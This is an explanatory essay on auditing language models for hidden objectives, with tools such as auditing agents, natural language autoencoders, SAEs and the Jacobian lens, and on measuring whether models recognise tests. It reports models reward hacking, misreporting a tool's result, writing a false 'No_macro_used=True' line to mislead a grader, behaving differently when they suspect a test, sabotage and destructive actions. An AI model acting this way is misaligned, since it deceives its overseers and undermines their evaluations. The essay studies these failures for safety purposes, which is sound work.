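A person can play this game only once, because they then know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh every time. Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore built an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the answer in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early idea, so they ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

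If ten independent agents each had a 13% chance of being right, there would be a 75% chance that at least one was, but someone combining their reports would still have to recognise the right one. Bricken and colleagues also used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated both figures.

They found that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to winning. Agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but they failed with one whose training data left out the synthetic documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that an SAE may just be a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

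An SAE feature in the Llama copy is a partial exception. Sheshadri and colleagues used an SAE that Goodfire had trained on the original Llama, without the documents. They looked at the 20 features most active at the start of the copy's answers. One also fired on the synthetic documents and when the copy used unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote.

In the original Llama, though, this feature mostly fires on technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms. An auditor who saw a label like "technical content" would probably have ignored the feature. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and say they aren't sure the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

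### The same game without the training data

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported a new version of the game to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in sentences. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that did not include the synthetic documents. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original paper. To win, the agent had to show in its report that the target model knew of its odd habits as documented biases of reward models, rather than just list the habits.

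The results depended on how much of the training data the agent could search:

| Data the agent could search | With the NLA | With the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Found the cause in about 12% of runs | Almost never found it |
| Pretraining data only | No better than searching alone, which did well | No reliable benefit |
| Pretraining and later training data | Better than without the NLA | No reliable benefit |

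The 12% figure comes from The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. Other press reports cite Anthropic as giving a range of 12% to 15%, compared with under 3% for agents without an NLA. The NLA clearly helped, but agents with one and no training data still failed about seven times out of eight.

In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and applied the NLA to the answer. Some of its descriptions called the chocolate an example of "known reward model biases" or similar. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected it to the other habits. The NLA helped agents find the reason for habits they had already seen, but didn't help them find significantly more habits.

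Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could also search the later training data. Those with the later data tended to assume that the fault came from there and looked in the wrong place. Those without it soon searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that NLAs were "almost a distraction" from this strategy. A developer who has the training data should probably start by searching it, although a real fault may not come with documents that explain it.

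The NLA may also have relied indirectly on the training data. Its training text did not include the documents, but both halves of the NLA started as copies of the target model, which had already learned from them. The verbaliser could have decoded "chocolate in a recipe" from the activation and supplied the explanation from what it had learned before it was copied. This hardly matters for this audit, because the target had learned the same information. It would matter if the auditor wanted to know what the target was computing at that moment.

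The choice of layer is a bigger concern. This NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through, the position Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in their main evaluations, often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't already know which layer to read, and so used the later one, would have missed the concept.

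The scoring may have helped the NLA as well. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric from Bricken and colleagues, to which the researchers added a clause giving credit for evidence from inside the model. The old rubric gave such evidence too little credit, so the change is reasonable, but it benefits the kind of tool the researchers were testing.

### Words that appear in misaligned models

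Gurnee and colleagues examined the model from Marks and colleagues' game with the Jacobian lens, which ranks the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say. They gave the model ordinary requests, such as "What is 17 times 23?", and applied the lens at the start of its answers. Most of the top words were unremarkable, such as "assistant" and "chat", but "reward" and "bias" were consistently among the top 25, even when the question had nothing to do with either. Neither word appeared when they used the Jacobian lens on a version of the model without the planted aim, or when they used the logit lens on the misaligned model.

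The comparison with a clean version makes this good evidence that the training left a readable trace. It is weaker evidence that an auditor would have noticed that trace, because Gurnee and colleagues already knew the secret when they chose which two words to count.

A second test model, from MacDiarmid and colleagues, had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating, such as by writing a program that passes its tests without doing its job. The model learned about such tricks from synthetic documents, practised on coding tasks that rewarded them, and then went through safety training that removed only part of the bad behaviour.

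Gurnee and colleagues gave this model 40 ordinary coding requests and read the lens at the first word of its answer, which they had fixed as "I". One request was for a program to check credit card numbers. The top words included "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". A model without this training showed almost none of them.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret these words as a sign of deceptive intent. However, many of them appeared once the model had learned from the documents, before anyone had rewarded it for cheating, so they may partly reflect a subject the model had read a lot about. But they also became more common after the coding practice and less common after the safety training, as you would expect if they also tracked a tendency to cheat.

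### Beliefs that a model doesn't state

Developers can test auditing tools on models with planted secrets, but they mainly need to audit models whose secrets nobody knows. Among other things, they look for *evaluation awareness*, which is when a model recognises that it is being tested. Such a model might behave better than it would with real users, making the test result misleading.

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after it learns that he is having an affair and is about to replace it. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the line "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

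Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned such observations into a measurement:

1. They pick 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript.
2. The NLA describes the activation at each token.
3. A language model grades whether each description refers to a test or benchmark.
4. If at least one of the 50 does, they count the whole transcript as aware.

They applied this to Opus 4.6 on seven tests of its alignment and nine of its capabilities. For comparison, they used real conversations, including 50 from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They counted two of those 50 (4%) as showing awareness of a possible test, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate of awareness was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, Opus never said that it might be in a test. It said so more than 5% of the time only on the blackmail test.

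A rate just above 5% is weak evidence, because a transcript counts if only one of its 50 descriptions is flagged, and this magnifies small errors. If the method wrongly flags one description in 1,000, it will wrongly flag 4.9% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The comparison group is also small, so with two cases in 50, the true rate for Claude Code could be as high as 14%. The evaluations with high rates are therefore much more convincing than the count of ten.

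Deciding what counts as awareness is also difficult. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions, so it applied their standard well. But it counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness. GPQA is a well-known set of difficult science questions, and a model could recognise the style of a question without believing it is being tested.

### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

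Nobody can compare these rates with what Opus really believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made three comparisons in which the belief should become stronger or weaker, and checked whether the measurement moved with it:

- **Tests and real use.** They compared the evaluations with real conversations, where awareness should be rarer, and it generally was.
- **Steering.** They computed the difference between Opus's activations on a prompt that said it was in a test and on a similar prompt that didn't. Adding this vector increased measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced awareness.
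- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts for 11 evaluations to sound like real requests. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just measured a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results show that the measurement responds to the right things, but an NLA that only summarised the text would also mention tests less often after Claude had removed the exam format. The steering result is also partly expected, because the researchers added a vector for "this is a test" and then found more descriptions that mentioned tests. This shows that the NLA can detect the vector, but not how often Opus forms the belief by itself.

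Gurnee and colleagues repeated the three comparisons using a score based on how highly the Jacobian lens ranked "fictional" and "simulation" relative to 100 unrelated words. Steering moved the score in the expected direction on all six evaluations, and realistic prompts lowered it on all 11, clearly on eight. In a separate set of transcripts, positions that the NLA pipeline flagged scored higher than unflagged ones about 85% of the time. Because the two methods work very differently, their agreement makes it unlikely that the NLA's references to tests were made up. But both could still be detecting text that looks like an exam.

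An intervention on Sonnet 4.5 gives better evidence of a belief. Across six versions of the blackmail test, Sonnet said that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs and never attempted blackmail. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the lens directions for words such as "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation". After this change, Sonnet mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

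A summary of the prompt would probably not have this effect. The list of words also included "fake" and "sham", so the intervention may have weakened more than the idea of a test. Sonnet still refused in most runs, usually because it judged that blackmail was wrong. Even so, a developer who saw only the original result of 0 of 180 would have been too confident about how the model would act in a situation it believed was real.

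The NLA measurement is not calibrated. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time, and the rate depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. The rate can also be too low. On the blackmail test, Opus stated its suspicion that it was being tested more often than the NLA detected it, because the sample often missed the relevant passage. If a model discusses the test for 60 tokens of a 4,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss that passage about 47% of the time. Even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to such a passage often didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measurement only to compare evaluations or conditions.

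Developers could also ask the model whether a transcript came from a test, but it might then notice clues it had missed the first time, or it might lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that an NLA would be less vulnerable to both problems.

### Explaining behaviour that people have already noticed

In several of the real audits, auditors first saw something odd and then used labels to explain it. For example, an automated audit of Opus 4.6's behaviour showed that the model sometimes ignored its tools' results. This led to the rigged-tool case, in which Opus reported its own answer, 491, instead of the tool's 492.

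Some of the NLA's descriptions in that case mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. From this timing, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. Timing can also be misleading. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a similar case, "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned anything. They attributed this to the system prompt, which described the tool calls as private. An auditor who saw only the word could have mistaken the prompt's effect for a plan to deceive.

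A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, looks more like real deception. The model had to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that run several commands at once. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA described the line as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output did not mention a grader.

Anyone who reads the script can see that the line is false. The NLA adds a motive, which is harder to confirm. The supporting experiment, with the formula that rewarded even numbers, used Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview was thinking about a grader when it wrote that line.

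Different tools can lead to different conclusions about such cases. Gurnee and colleagues gave an auditing agent six transcripts from Opus 4.6 and 18 claims about what the model had been doing internally. The agent judged each claim using readouts from one tool. It did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with an NLA on four of the six transcripts. One of the exceptions was the conversation in which Opus answered in Russian. The Jacobian lens showed no Russian words before "vodka", so the agent rejected the claim from the NLA that Opus already represented the user as Russian by then.

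The benchmark counted that as an error because Gurnee and colleagues took its correct answers from the NLA study. But either tool could be wrong. The lens may have missed a concept that doesn't fit into single words, or the verbaliser may have guessed the user's background from subtle clues in the activation. The faulty training examples that the researchers later found make the NLA's account more plausible, but they don't show when Opus first represented the user as Russian.

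### How well the results carry over to real faults

A planted secret is probably easier to find than one that develops by accident. Marks and colleagues trained their model on many documents that named its aim and described it in detail. Training on such a narrow subject can leave traces that show up even when the model processes unrelated text, which may be why "reward" and "bias" appeared after a question about multiplication. A model that gradually learned from millions of ordinary conversations to flatter its users might have no single concept for auditors to find.

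Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They used several training methods, and models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than others. Training the models not to confess these behaviours cut confessions to under 2%, yet the auditing agent did best with tools that use only a model's answers. This is some evidence that skilful questioning can reveal a behaviour that a model won't confess to, and an auditor should try it before training an expensive NLA.

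Questioning also worked in a simpler trial. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a person working with an auditing agent could recognise models trained to sabotage Anthropic. The pair caught all three saboteurs and didn't flag either of two harmless models. However, the saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide their sabotage, so an audit should do at least this well.

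Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. Its staff helped build *AuditBench*, and in the May 2026 game the target, the auditor and the grader were all versions of Claude. The researchers report many results that count against their own methods, including the failure to find the concept at one layer. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests on Claude itself, but they can run similar ones on the Llama copy of the test model.

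Anthropic already relies on such methods in its system cards, its reports on testing new models. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic also reported that the model often recognised tests or reasoned about grading, and that its text didn't always show this. The model's written reasoning was denser and harder to follow than earlier models', which makes tools that don't depend on that text more useful.

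Later system cards show how much these assessments can still depend on events. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. In September, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. People could see the models' behavior in those incidents without reading activations.
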